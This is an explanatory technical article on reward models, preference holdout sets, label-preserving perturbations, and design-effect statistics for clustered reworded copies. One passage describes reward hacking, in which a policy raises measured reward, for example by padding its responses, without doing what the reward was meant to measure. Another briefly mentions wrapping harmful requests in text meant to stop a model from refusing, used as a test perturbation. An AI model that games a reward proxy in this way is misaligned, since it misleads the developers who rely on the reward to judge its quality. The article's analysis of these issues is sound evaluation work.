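# Data augmentation for small holdout sets in preference learning, and whether it improves generalisation

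## Preference data, reward models and the uses of a holdout set

Preference learning trains AI systems on comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a model learns from many such judgements what people tend to favour. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps: training a language model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human comparisons and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model so that its responses earn a higher reward.

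Developers check the outcome on a holdout set, meaning examples that they keep out of training. When the examples need human judgement, the set often contains only a few dozen or a few hundred. Developers often enlarge a small set through data augmentation, in which a program rewords each example, adds typos or changes the format. This can turn fifty examples into five hundred, but whether the larger set is more useful depends on its purpose.

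### From a comparison to a score

Comparisons suit tasks that have no single correct answer. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two passable poems. Nobody can look up which is better, but most readers can pick a favourite. Their choice produces a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better.

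A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and preferences is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and assumes that item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r take any value, and dividing top and bottom by e^r₁ then gives

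P(response 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, written σ(r₁ − r₂). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Training looks for the model weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice that means minimising, on average over the pairs, the loss

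−log σ(r_better − r_worse).

When a reward model scores one response 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13 if that ranking is right and 2.13 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes dominate the correction.

The formula yields a probability because people often disagree. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, contains 1,331 verified pairs. In a double-blind check of 5% of them, human annotators agreed with one another about 80% of the time. Some of a reward model's measured errors on such a test must therefore be disagreements over the label.

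The standard measure is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. Random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares one good response with three bad ones in most of its parts, which lowers the guessing rate to 25% and leaves more room to tell strong models apart. Ranking accuracy ignores the margin between scores, so a good response that wins by a hundredth of a point counts the same as one that wins by ten points.

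### Explicit and implicit reward models

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, in one of two main ways. The language model turns a prompt and its response into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation h. An explicit reward model adds a small layer, the scoring head, which multiplies these numbers by learned weights u and sums the results to give the reward r = u · h.

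An implicit reward model has no added part. Its score compares the probability that the trained model π assigns to a response with the probability that a reference model assigns to it, normally the same model before this training:

r = β log( π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt) ),

where β is a fixed positive constant. A response scores high if training has made it more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, relies on this kind of score.

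Explicit and implicit reward models can share their data, loss and starting model and still generalise differently. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from six language models and tested them on paraphrased or translated responses. The implicit models more often did worse. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, where the subject changed as well as the wording. Training an implicit model to score a response higher raises the probability of the particular words in it, and a response with the same meaning in other words may gain nothing, or even lose. Rewording responses can therefore change how an implicit model ranks them even when an explicit model's ranking stays the same.

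### How a reward steers a policy, and where that goes wrong

The policy is the model whose outputs the reward helps to train or select. The simplest method leaves its weights alone. In best-of-n, a program samples n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. As Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set it out, the goal is to maximise

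average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from where it began, and λ sets the price of moving.

Both methods search for high scores, and a score is true quality plus some error. The error seldom determines which of two candidates wins, but among thousands, a few mediocre responses are likely to have large errors in their favour, and picking the top score tends to select them. This leads to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the policy doing what the reward was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem to the method's structure, because the reward is always a compressed proxy for what people want. Response length is a familiar example. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) note that annotators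 may favour longer responses more often than not, that a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and that preference training sets are usually small enough to make such overfitting likely. Optimising a policy against that reward model then produces padded responses.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. Much smaller reward models learned from its comparisons and then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the large model scored their choices. By the usual formula, choosing the best of n responses moves a policy a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and only 8 for n = 8,192. Earlier work had shown that true reward rises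 roughly with the square root of this distance up to some point, then falls. Aouad and colleagues found that the maximum gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constant terms, this means that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the maximum gain by about 1.4. The study removed duplicate comparisons and used a model as the judge, so its result does not cover reworded copies or human judges.

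In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified policy that a reward model's wrong score hardly matters on a response the policy almost never gives. A score that is too low can even help if it steers training away from a mediocre response the policy would otherwise settle on. The errors that matter therefore depend on the policy, and a holdout set of responses from another model can miss them.

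A verifiable reward replaces the learned model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the software passes its tests. This removes one source of error, but Shang and colleagues point out that checks on mathematics usually skip the intermediate steps, and that no finite set of software tests covers everything a program might do.

### Three uses of a holdout set

People use the same held-out pairs for three jobs, and the jobs make different demands.

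A reward model's performance is how often it would rank new pairs correctly. An estimate of this is reliable only if the sampled pairs resemble the cases the model will be used on, and if there are enough of them to keep sampling error small.

It is easier to use a holdout set to choose between models or checkpoints (saved stages of one training run) than to measure how good one model is, because only the differences between scores matter. All candidates are scored on the same pairs, so an unlucky draw of hard pairs lowers every score. But when the scores are close, part of the best candidate's lead is due to chance, and its score tends to overestimate how good it is.

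Detecting overfitting requires comparing a model's performance over time, or on seen and unseen data. If ranking accuracy keeps rising on the training pairs while it stalls or drops on the held-out ones, the reward model is learning peculiarities of its training set. To avoid this, people commonly train reward models for only one pass over the preference data, a practice Lambert describes. This may be too cautious, because eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained and listed had gone through the data twice. For a policy, the warning sign is a reward that rises while people's judgements of its responses to held-out prompts do not improve. The test fails if reworded copies of the same item appear in both the training and held-out sets, because the model can then do well on the held-out copies by memorising the training ones.

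### Why the sets are small

Price is the usual explanation, though for everyday chat it is a weaker one than it sounds. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an annotated pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. At those rates another 150 pairs would cost at most $105 and twelve and a half hours of work. A team that can buy labels on such terms has little reason to manufacture copies for its holdout set. (Training data is another matter. Lambert speaks of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.)

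Expert judgement is expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. It also cites a benchmark of about 300 research-level mathematics problems produced by more than 60 mathematicians, in which some categories contain fewer than three problems. Neither is a preference dataset, but labelling preference pairs about contracts requires the same legal expertise.

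Rarity is a separate obstacle, and spending more helps less with it. If a behaviour turns up in one conversation in a thousand, finding fifty instances means searching about 50,000 conversations before labelling starts. Dividing a set by skill makes each part smaller still. Malik and colleagues began with around 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after filtering, but these cover six skills, with between 102 and 495 prompts each. Sets also go out of date. Lambert reports that the best comparisons for training are between responses from the model being trained, and if the same holds for testing, each new version of a policy needs new pairs.

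### Fifty pairs

Take a holdout set of fifty human-labelled pairs, of which a reward model ranks forty correctly. Its ranking accuracy is 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and asks how far the score on the draw is likely to lie from the score on the population. For independent items that are simply right or wrong, the standard error is

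√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 ) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. The customary 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 69% to 91%. A reward model that is right two times in three lies just outside it, and one that is right nine times in ten lies inside.

Even that interval is slightly unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small tests with a known true accuracy, and with 100 items the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every item right, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is shifted towards 50% and never shrinks to zero width. For 40 correct answers out of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%.

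The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it to 2.8 points takes 200 pairs, and reducing it to one point takes 1,600. These pairs have to be independent. Adding four rewordings of each of the fifty would make a file of 250 pairs, but the copies share their prompts, responses and human labels, so their effective sample size, the number of independent pairs that would give the same precision, is smaller than 250.

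### Two acts under one name

A developer could augment the fifty pairs in two ways. The first is to enlarge the test set by rewording the pairs and scoring the unchanged reward model on the originals and copies together. This cannot improve the model, but it can make the estimate of its performance more or less accurate. The second is to enlarge the training set by training the reward model on the copies, or by using reworded prompts to train a policy, in the hope that the trained model handles new cases better. This does change the model, and the developer needs separate, untouched examples to find out whether it has improved.

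Wu and colleagues altered the pairs of an existing benchmark in 28 ways to see how often the rankings changed. Separately, they trained reward models to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. The altered test pairs are useful for measuring sensitivity to wording, but the uncertainty in the fifty-pair example comes from having seen too few different prompts and responses.

A small set of human labels therefore raises two questions. The first is how much perturbed copies add to a measurement for each of the three uses of a holdout set. The second is whether training on the copies instead helps the model generalise better to prompts and responses that are new in substance, or only to new wordings of the old ones.

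## Kinds of perturbation and when the preference label survives them

A perturbation is an automatic change to a prompt or a response, such as a paraphrase, a typo or a new layout. Nobody judges the new pair, so it inherits the original pair's label on the assumption that the same response is still better. When that assumption holds, the perturbation is label-preserving.

Wu and colleagues illustrate their benchmark, reWordBench, with a pair of responses to the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The better response is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins", which presumably lost because it names three animals instead of two. A program can change this pair in ways that affect the label quite differently.

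| What the change does | Example | Label of the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | The prompt now asks for two species "that inhabit the sea" | As before |
| Shifts the meaning or style, but should not affect the ranking | Quotation marks surround both responses | As before |
| Alters the quality on purpose | "Dolphin and eagle" competes with "Dolphin and shark" | New: the shark answer is better |
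| Makes the responses equally good | "Shark and dolphin" replaces the worse response | Tie |

A perturbation can change a question's meaning without changing its correct label. For *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), five students compared 800 perturbed exam-style questions with the originals. In one of the four datasets, they judged that the meaning was unchanged in 87% of cases and the correct answer in 91%. In another, the figures were 94% and 99%. Some test sets depend on labels surviving such changes. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) expanded a set of yes-or-no reading questions from about 3,200 items to 29,300, partly by placing a randomly chosen passage before or after the text, which should not change the right answer. Both studies used questions with fixed answers, so they bear on preference pairs only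 by analogy.

Other perturbations deliberately change a response's quality to test whether a grader detects the difference. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a test suite for language models that grade responses, includes rewrites that keep a response's topic and structure but clearly violate the grading rules. A reliable grader should reverse its verdict on these rewrites, but keep it when only the layout or wording changes. A holdout set made entirely of harmless rewordings cannot show whether a model misses real differences in quality. Pairs with new labels or ties can also be used as training data.

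General-purpose augmentation tools mix harmless and harmful changes. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) contains 117 transformations, including some that imitate Yoda's word order, substitute antonyms or remove negations. Contributors tagged each transformation by hand according to whether it always preserves meaning, may change it or always changes it. The tags are a useful first filter, but they describe transformations in general and don't establish whether the preference label on a particular pair still holds.

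### The ranking condition

Let x be the prompt, y_w the better response, y_l the worse one, and RM(x, y) the reward model's score. A tilde marks the altered version of each text. Wu and colleagues expect a robust reward model to satisfy

1[ RM(x, y_w) > RM(x, y_l) ] = 1[ RM(x̃, ỹ_w) > RM(x̃, ỹ_l) ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. In words, the model ranks the altered pair the same way as the original. A model that ranks both wrongly also satisfies the condition, which is why the benchmark reports ranking accuracy before and after each change.

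A stricter test would require the scores to stay about the same, RM(x, y) ≈ RM(x̃, ỹ). That is reasonable if the altered text is equivalent in every respect, but few automatic changes produce such text. Quotation marks around a response don't change its meaning but arguably make its style worse, so a lower score could be justified. If both responses are quoted, both scores should fall by about the same amount. Scores of 3 and 1 might become 2 and 0, which preserves the ranking.

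This reasoning holds only if the change affects both responses about equally, and it may not. A long response can still be clear with several typos in it, but a single typo may remove half the content of a three-word answer. In one of the benchmark's examples, deleting characters turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin and hark".

The condition also leaves out people. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) adds them by writing h for the true human valuation of a response and requiring both

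h(x, y_w) > h(x, y_l) and h(x̃, ỹ_w) > h(x̃, ỹ_l).

The label survives exactly when the inequality on the right holds. Nobody can observe h directly, so evidence that the inequality holds has to come from a new human judgement of the altered pair, or from a substitute for one.

That inequality is debatable for one of the same paper's perturbations, which appends a warning to the better response, for example that it "may be harmful or misleading", and praise to the worse one. The paper counts this as label-preserving because the substance of each response is unchanged. But if the question is when the Declaration of Independence was signed, a reader who does not know could sensibly prefer the answer without the warning. Whether the label survives depends on whether the reader is supposed to treat the warning as part of the response.

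### The main families

Templates put existing text into a fixed frame. Wu and colleagues add ten quotation marks on each side, put spaces around punctuation, or append an invented Twitter handle or a phrase such as "and true is true". These are the easiest perturbations to justify, because a person can inspect the frame once and know what it does to every example. More elaborate frames need more care. One encodes the prompt by shifting each letter two places along the alphabet, but its printed instructions describe a shift of thirteen.

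Natural noise imitates the variation in real text. A language model paraphrases the prompt and responses, or a translation program translates them from English to Spanish and back five times. Other programs convert the text to speech and back, swap neighbouring letters, simulate wrong keystrokes or delete a word. Wu and colleagues do not guarantee that these changes preserve meaning. They apply them to everything except mathematics and code, which is sensible because a single symbol there can decide which answer is right.

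Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, match the noise to its likely source. They add typos and stray links to prompts because users make typos and paste in stray links. Language models rarely misspell words but vary a great deal in style, so they alter responses with synonyms, Markdown formatting, translation into another language or extra length. Lengthening a response risks changing the preference label because it adds detail, and missing detail may be the reason the worse response lost.

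Domain-specific perturbations change features that are irrelevant in a particular field. Minifying a program shortens its variable names and removes unnecessary spaces without changing what it does, so both responses become equally hard to read. In the mathematics benchmark that Wu and colleagues started from, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every incorrect one had it under a heading, so they swapped the two formats. The swap changes the two responses differently, but the format doesn't affect whether an answer is right, and swapping removes a cue that a reward model could have learned instead of the mathematics. For safety, they wrap a harmful request in text meant to stop a model from refusing, and the refusal should remain the better response.

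Preference learning also covers behaviour without text. For example, people may compare two short clips of a simulated robot. A program can then cut a shorter segment from each clip and keep the label, which often still holds because the segments show the same behaviour.

Some methods change an example's embedding, the hidden representation h, instead of its text. In an explicit reward model, where r = u · h, adding a small vector e to h changes the score by exactly u · e. This takes little compute and is easy to control, but it produces no altered response to read, so a person can't confirm the label. Embedding changes are therefore a poor way to enlarge a test set, even if they help in training.

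### How a copy gets the wrong label

Deleting a word can reverse the preference in the ocean example. The transformation removes one random word from the prompt and one from each response. "Dolphin and shark" has three words, and two of the three possible deletions leave only one animal. The worse response has eight words, three of which are animals, and removing any of those three leaves exactly two, as the prompt requested. If every word is equally likely to be deleted, then without filtering both changes occur together in 2/3 × 3/8 = 1/4 of the copies.

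One such copy pairs "Dolphin and" with "Common ocean animals include whales, and dolphins". The response that used to be worse now names two ocean animals and the other names one, but "Dolphin and" is still labelled as better. If a reward model correctly prefers the other response, the test will count that as an error.

A paraphraser can also make the preference label wrong by correcting an error in the worse response. Suppose that response gives the capital of Australia as Sydney. A language model asked to reword it may write Canberra, because it has learned to produce correct text. Both responses are then right and the pair is a tie, but the old label remains. Wu and colleagues instructed their paraphraser to keep the meaning completely the same, which makes such corrections less likely but doesn't rule them out.

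In some prompts the exact wording is the task. Adding typos to a proofreading request changes the correct answer, and so does paraphrasing a request for a sentence without the letter e. Subtler cases involve the audience or tone. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, each prompt is written to suit one of several responses in different styles. A terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one suits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. A paraphrase that drops the word "legal" or the mention of teenagers could change which response is best. The benchmark includes two paraphrases of each prompt, but its paraphrasers had instructions to preserve the underlying preference.

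Typos do much more harm in numbers than in words. Most readers can decode "ocaen", but they can't tell that "1954" was once "1945", or that a deadline of 3 days used to be 30. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people compare 45 prompts with versions containing light, moderate and severe typos. A version passed only if it kept both the overall meaning and the information needed for the task. The researchers warn that heavier typos can destroy information the task depends on, and they treat the severe setting as a stress test, not as everyday typing. A damaged prompt can lose the detail that made one response better than another, though this does not always reverse the preference.

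Cropping a clip can remove the moment that decided the comparison. Suppose robot A moves smoothly for nine seconds, earning 1 point a second, then drops the cup it is carrying and loses 10 points. Robot B moves clumsily for ten seconds, earning half a point a second, and doesn't drop its cup. B wins by 5 to −1 over the full clips. If the final second is cropped from both, A wins by 9 to 4.5 and the original label is wrong.

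Searching for copies that flip a reward model's ranking makes label errors more common among the copies kept. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a program finds the words to which the reward model is most sensitive and has GPT-4o rewrite them, for up to fifteen rounds, until the ranking flips. This is a reasonable way to show that a weakness exists, but a holdout set built from these flips can greatly overstate it. Suppose 5% of rewrites really do reverse which response is better, and a good reward model flips on all of those and on 10% of the others. Then about a third of the flips collected (5 out of 14.5 per hundred rewrites) are correct responses to a changed pair. The search also discards every copy the model ranked correctly, which exaggerates the weakness further.

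### Checks on the label, and what they miss

The easiest check is to measure how similar the copy is to the original. An encoder model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Wu and colleagues require a score of at least 0.7 for back-translation, conversion to speech and back, and word deletion, and they try again up to ten times if a copy falls short. This removes copies that have drifted far from the original, but it is badly suited to catching a lost "not" or a changed digit, because nearly all of the text is still the same. One of their speech-converted examples, which presumably passed the check, reads "Dolphin in Shark".

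A judge model tests meaning more directly. For *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 perturbations, Tran (2026) had a language model judge whether 313 altered texts meant the same as their originals. It approved every formatting change but only 74% of word-level changes, such as typos, synonyms and dropped words. Tran also measured edit distance, the amount of text that changed, in case the judge was merely approving nearly identical texts. This is a good way to catch perturbations that change almost nothing, but it can't catch small changes that destroy the meaning. The judge can also be lenient. It accepted a rewrite that changed the start of a question from "What is the capital of France" to "Why did the capital of France".

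A more basic problem is that these checks compare each text with its own earlier version, while the preference label compares two responses. Two small changes, each acceptable alone, can together change which response is better when the two are close in quality.

Average accuracy is another indirect signal of whether a perturbation preserves meaning. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compared 26 models on original and perturbed statistics questions, sampling 30 answers to each version. The differences centred on zero, so the perturbations did not systematically help or mislead the models, though the paper notes that this does not rule out problems with individual changes. A stable average can also hide many changed answers. Tran found that swapping easily confused words altered around fifty answers on each model but left accuracy almost unchanged. A fall in accuracy does not prove that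 the meaning changed, either. When Dhole and colleagues grouped their transformations by tag, those tagged as highly meaning-preserving caused a larger average drop than those tagged as possibly changing the meaning.

Human spot checks are better evidence, but the samples are usually small. For *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompt wording, three experts rated 35 examples for each combination of benchmark and perturbation. They judged that the vast majority kept the crucial information, and a judge model agreed with them 94% of the time. But when almost every copy is sound, a judge that approved everything would also have high agreement. If 5% of copies are bad, a random sample of 35 has about a one in six chance of containing none of them. A sample of 59 is needed for a 95% chance of containing at least one.

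The most direct way to check whether a preference label survives a perturbation is to show people the altered pair without its old label and ask which response is better. They should judge some unaltered pairs the same way, because people disagree about those too (about a fifth of the time on the legal questions in *LegalRewardBench*), and only the extra disagreement on altered pairs is due to the perturbation. Checking a sample is worthwhile, but checking every altered pair removes most of the reason for making them, because the same people could have labelled new pairs instead.

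### What wrong labels do to the score

If 5% of the copies have reversed labels, a perfect reward model scores 95% on them. More generally, let a be the model's true accuracy and ε the share of reversed labels. If the model is equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled copies, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε.

With ε = 5%, a model whose true accuracy is 90% scores 86%, and one whose true accuracy is 80% scores 77%, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to nine. Unmarked ties lower a perfect model's score about half as much as flipped labels do, because the model will match a meaningless label half the time. If 5% of copies are unmarked ties, it scores 97.5%.

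Making more copies does not reduce this bias. If a holdout set has 50 correctly labelled originals and 200 copies, ten of which have reversed labels, a perfect model scores 240 out of 250, or 96%. With 2,000 copies and the same error rate, it scores 95.1%, and the error bar is narrower even though the score is still too low.

Reversed labels can also make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose two reward models rank all fifty originals correctly. The first also ranks all 200 copies correctly, including ten where the perturbation changed which response is better. The second ranks every copy like its original, so it gets those ten wrong. If the copies keep their original labels, the first model scores 95% on them and the second scores 100%.

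## How much evidence reworded copies add to a small holdout set

Suppose someone has checked every copy and removed any wrong labels, and each of the fifty pairs now has ten wordings, the original and nine rewordings that preserve its label. The reward model ranks 400 of the 500 rows correctly. Its ranking accuracy is still 80%, but the formula for independent items now gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points instead of 5.7.

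That improvement rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Each row is an observation, because the reward model could rank it rightly or wrongly.
2. The average of n independent observations, each with variance σ², has a standard error of σ/√n.
3. The 500 rows are independent draws from the cases on which people will use the reward model.

Correctly labelled copies are observations, but the formula assumes independent rows, and these rows are not independent. A reward model that has never learnt the capital of Australia will probably prefer the wrong answer in all ten wordings, so the last nine rows mostly repeat the first. The holdout set contains only fifty draws from the population of cases, one for each source item, and each draw largely determined the results on ten rows.

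In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) describes an extreme case in which the test set for a medical triage classifier had 17,942 rows built from nine Kinyarwanda sentences. A program added greetings, times and closing lines to these sentences, producing about 7,700 rows a second, while a speaker needed minutes to write each new sentence. One sentence accounted for half the rows. If the classifier treats all versions of a sentence alike, the set is worth at most 1 / (0.5² + 8 × 0.0625²), or 3.6, equally weighted observations. Bayizere calculated that measuring overall accuracy to the project's standard would take 710 distinct sentences.

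Reworded copies can add some evidence to a small holdout set, because a model doesn't always give the same result on different wordings of an item. The more alike the results are, the less evidence the copies add.

### The design effect

Score each row 1 if the reward model ranks it correctly and 0 if not. With accuracy p, the variance of one row is σ² = p(1 − p). The intra-cluster correlation ρ is the correlation between the results on two versions of the same source item. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it equivalently as a share of variance:

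ρ = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items).

At 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.8, a reward model that ranks one wording correctly has a 96% chance of ranking another wording of the same item correctly. If it gets the first wrong, the chance is 16%. With ρ = 0.3, these chances are 86% and 56%.

Now take K source items with m versions each. The results on one item have m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Adding these up and dividing by m² gives the variance of the item's average:

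σ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m.

The source items are independent of one another, so averaging over K of them divides this by K:

Var(overall average) = σ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (Km).

For Km independent rows the variance would be σ²/(Km). The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. Dividing the number of rows by it gives the effective sample size:

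n_eff = Km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

As m grows, the effective sample size rises towards K/ρ but never exceeds it. The figures below are the standard errors in percentage points for the fifty pairs at 80% accuracy, with the effective sample size in brackets.

| Wordings per item | Rows | If rows were independent | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5.7 | 5.7 (50) | 5.7 (50) |
| 5 | 250 | 2.5 | 3.8 (114) | 5.2 (60) |
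| 10 | 500 | 1.8 | 3.4 (135) | 5.1 (61) |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.6 | 3.1 (163) | 5.1 (62) |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 3.1 (167) | 5.1 (62.5) |

With ρ = 0.8, rewording adds at most as much evidence as thirteen newly labelled pairs, however many copies are made. Labelling thirteen pairs would cost less than ten dollars at the prices for everyday chat in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. With ρ = 0.3, using ten wordings of each pair adds as much evidence as 85 new pairs, which could save a substantial amount if lawyers do the labelling.

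The ceiling also means that some targets are out of reach. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the variance formula for the number of observations that a single cluster needs in order to match n₀ independent ones:

m = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ).

Halving the standard error on the fifty pairs takes an effective sample size of 200, so each source item must provide as much information as four independent items. That takes sixteen wordings per item if ρ is 0.2, and no number of wordings is enough if ρ is 0.25 or higher. Only new source items, whether people or models write them, raise K.

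### How alike results on copies are

Published values of ρ vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 language models, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.91, which gave a design effect of about 40. The benchmark's thousands of questions therefore carried as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this widened the 95% interval at 75% accuracy from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

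Miller reports standard errors for a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the relationship between versions of the same problem raises the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Squaring the ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies that ρ is about 0.28. ρ is probably higher for English paraphrases, because translations also test how well a model knows each language and so give it more ways to pass one version and fail another.

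Asking a model the same question repeatedly also adds little evidence. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. On one dataset, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Studies that pool several models' answers to the same prompts have found lower correlations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, measured 0.17, and *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, measured 0.26. A single model's results are probably more alike, because different models can fail on different prompts. Even these modest correlations matter when each prompt has many responses. The Gemini audit had about 25 per prompt, and its 8,830 responses had an effective sample size of about 1,716.

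All these figures describe language models that answer questions or grade answers. None describes a reward model that ranks reworded preference pairs, so a developer should estimate ρ from the holdout set.

### Estimating ρ and the standard error

Suppose the reward model ranks 37 of the 50 source items correctly in all ten wordings, 7 incorrectly in all ten, and 6 correctly in exactly five. It then ranks 400 of the 500 rows correctly.

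A quick estimate of ρ starts from the disagreement rate d. This is the chance that two different wordings of the same item, picked at random, give one right and one wrong ranking. For unrelated results the rate would be 2p(1 − p), so

ρ ≈ 1 − d / (2p(1 − p)).

If an item is ranked correctly in five wordings and incorrectly in the other five, 25 of its 45 pairs of wordings disagree. Six of the fifty items are split this way and the rest have no disagreements, so d = (6/50) × (25/45) = 0.067. Dividing d by 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and subtracting the result from 1 gives ρ ≈ 0.79.

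The textbook method, one-way analysis of variance, compares the spread between item averages with the spread within items, and gives 0.80 here. The two methods don't always agree this closely. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), which studies documents of 3 to 197 sentences, notes that a count-based estimate and an analysis of variance weight clusters differently and diverge when the correlation varies between clusters. Making the same number of copies of every source item avoids most of this problem. If a filter has rejected some copies and left the numbers slightly unequal, using the average number of copies per item in the design effect is a reasonable approximation.

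A clustered standard error uses the results directly, without an estimate of ρ. Miller starts from the usual squared standard error and adds a term for every two results in the same cluster. Rearranged, the formula is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) ]² ),

where s_ic is the result on version i of source item c, and s̄ is the overall accuracy. For each source item, the analyst adds up how far its results lie from 0.8. Ten correct rankings give 10 × 0.2 = 2, ten wrong ones give −8, and five of each give −3. Squaring these totals and adding them over the fifty items gives

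37 × 4 + 7 × 64 + 6 × 9 = 650.

The standard error is √650 / 500 = 0.051, or 5.1 points, nearly three times the 1.8 points calculated from the row count. Miller found a similar ratio on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. When every item has the same number of copies, averaging each item's copies and calculating the standard error from the fifty averages gives practically the same answer.

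The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that draws whole clusters at random with replacement. For the fifty pairs, this means drawing fifty source items, each with all its wordings, recalculating the accuracy, and repeating the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual rows would instead estimate how the score might change with more wordings of the same items, which Bayizere says nobody wants to know.

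Several recent studies follow the same convention. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) counts each prompt as one unit, however many responses the model gives, because responses to the same prompt are correlated. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, analyses results by scenario. It traces the principle to the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert, who used "pseudoreplication" to mean counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units.

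Comparing two reward models on the same holdout set requires a different calculation, because hard items lower both scores and some of their effect cancels out. *Who Gets Named* points out that applying a single score's design effect to this comparison corrects in the wrong direction. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' results on each row and applying the clustered formula to those differences. The copies still belong in clusters, because two models that differ on one wording of an item are likely to differ on the others.

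### When source items are few

A clustered standard error can be unreliable on a small set. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions, and intervals from Miller's clustered formula contained the true accuracy too rarely, as the usual intervals did. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every size.

The Bayesian model assumes that each source item has its own probability of a correct result, θ_c. These probabilities vary around the overall accuracy θ:

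θ_c ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

The beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1. A large d keeps the item probabilities close to θ, and a small d pushes them towards 0 or 1. In this model ρ = 1/(1 + d), so the method estimates accuracy and correlation together. A program draws thousands of candidate pairs of θ and d, weights each pair by how well it fits the number of correct results on each item, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted θ values as the interval. Bowyer and colleagues generated their test data from this same model, which favours the method. When they changed the distribution of true accuracies, the method's coverage generally remained at least as good as that of the usual intervals.

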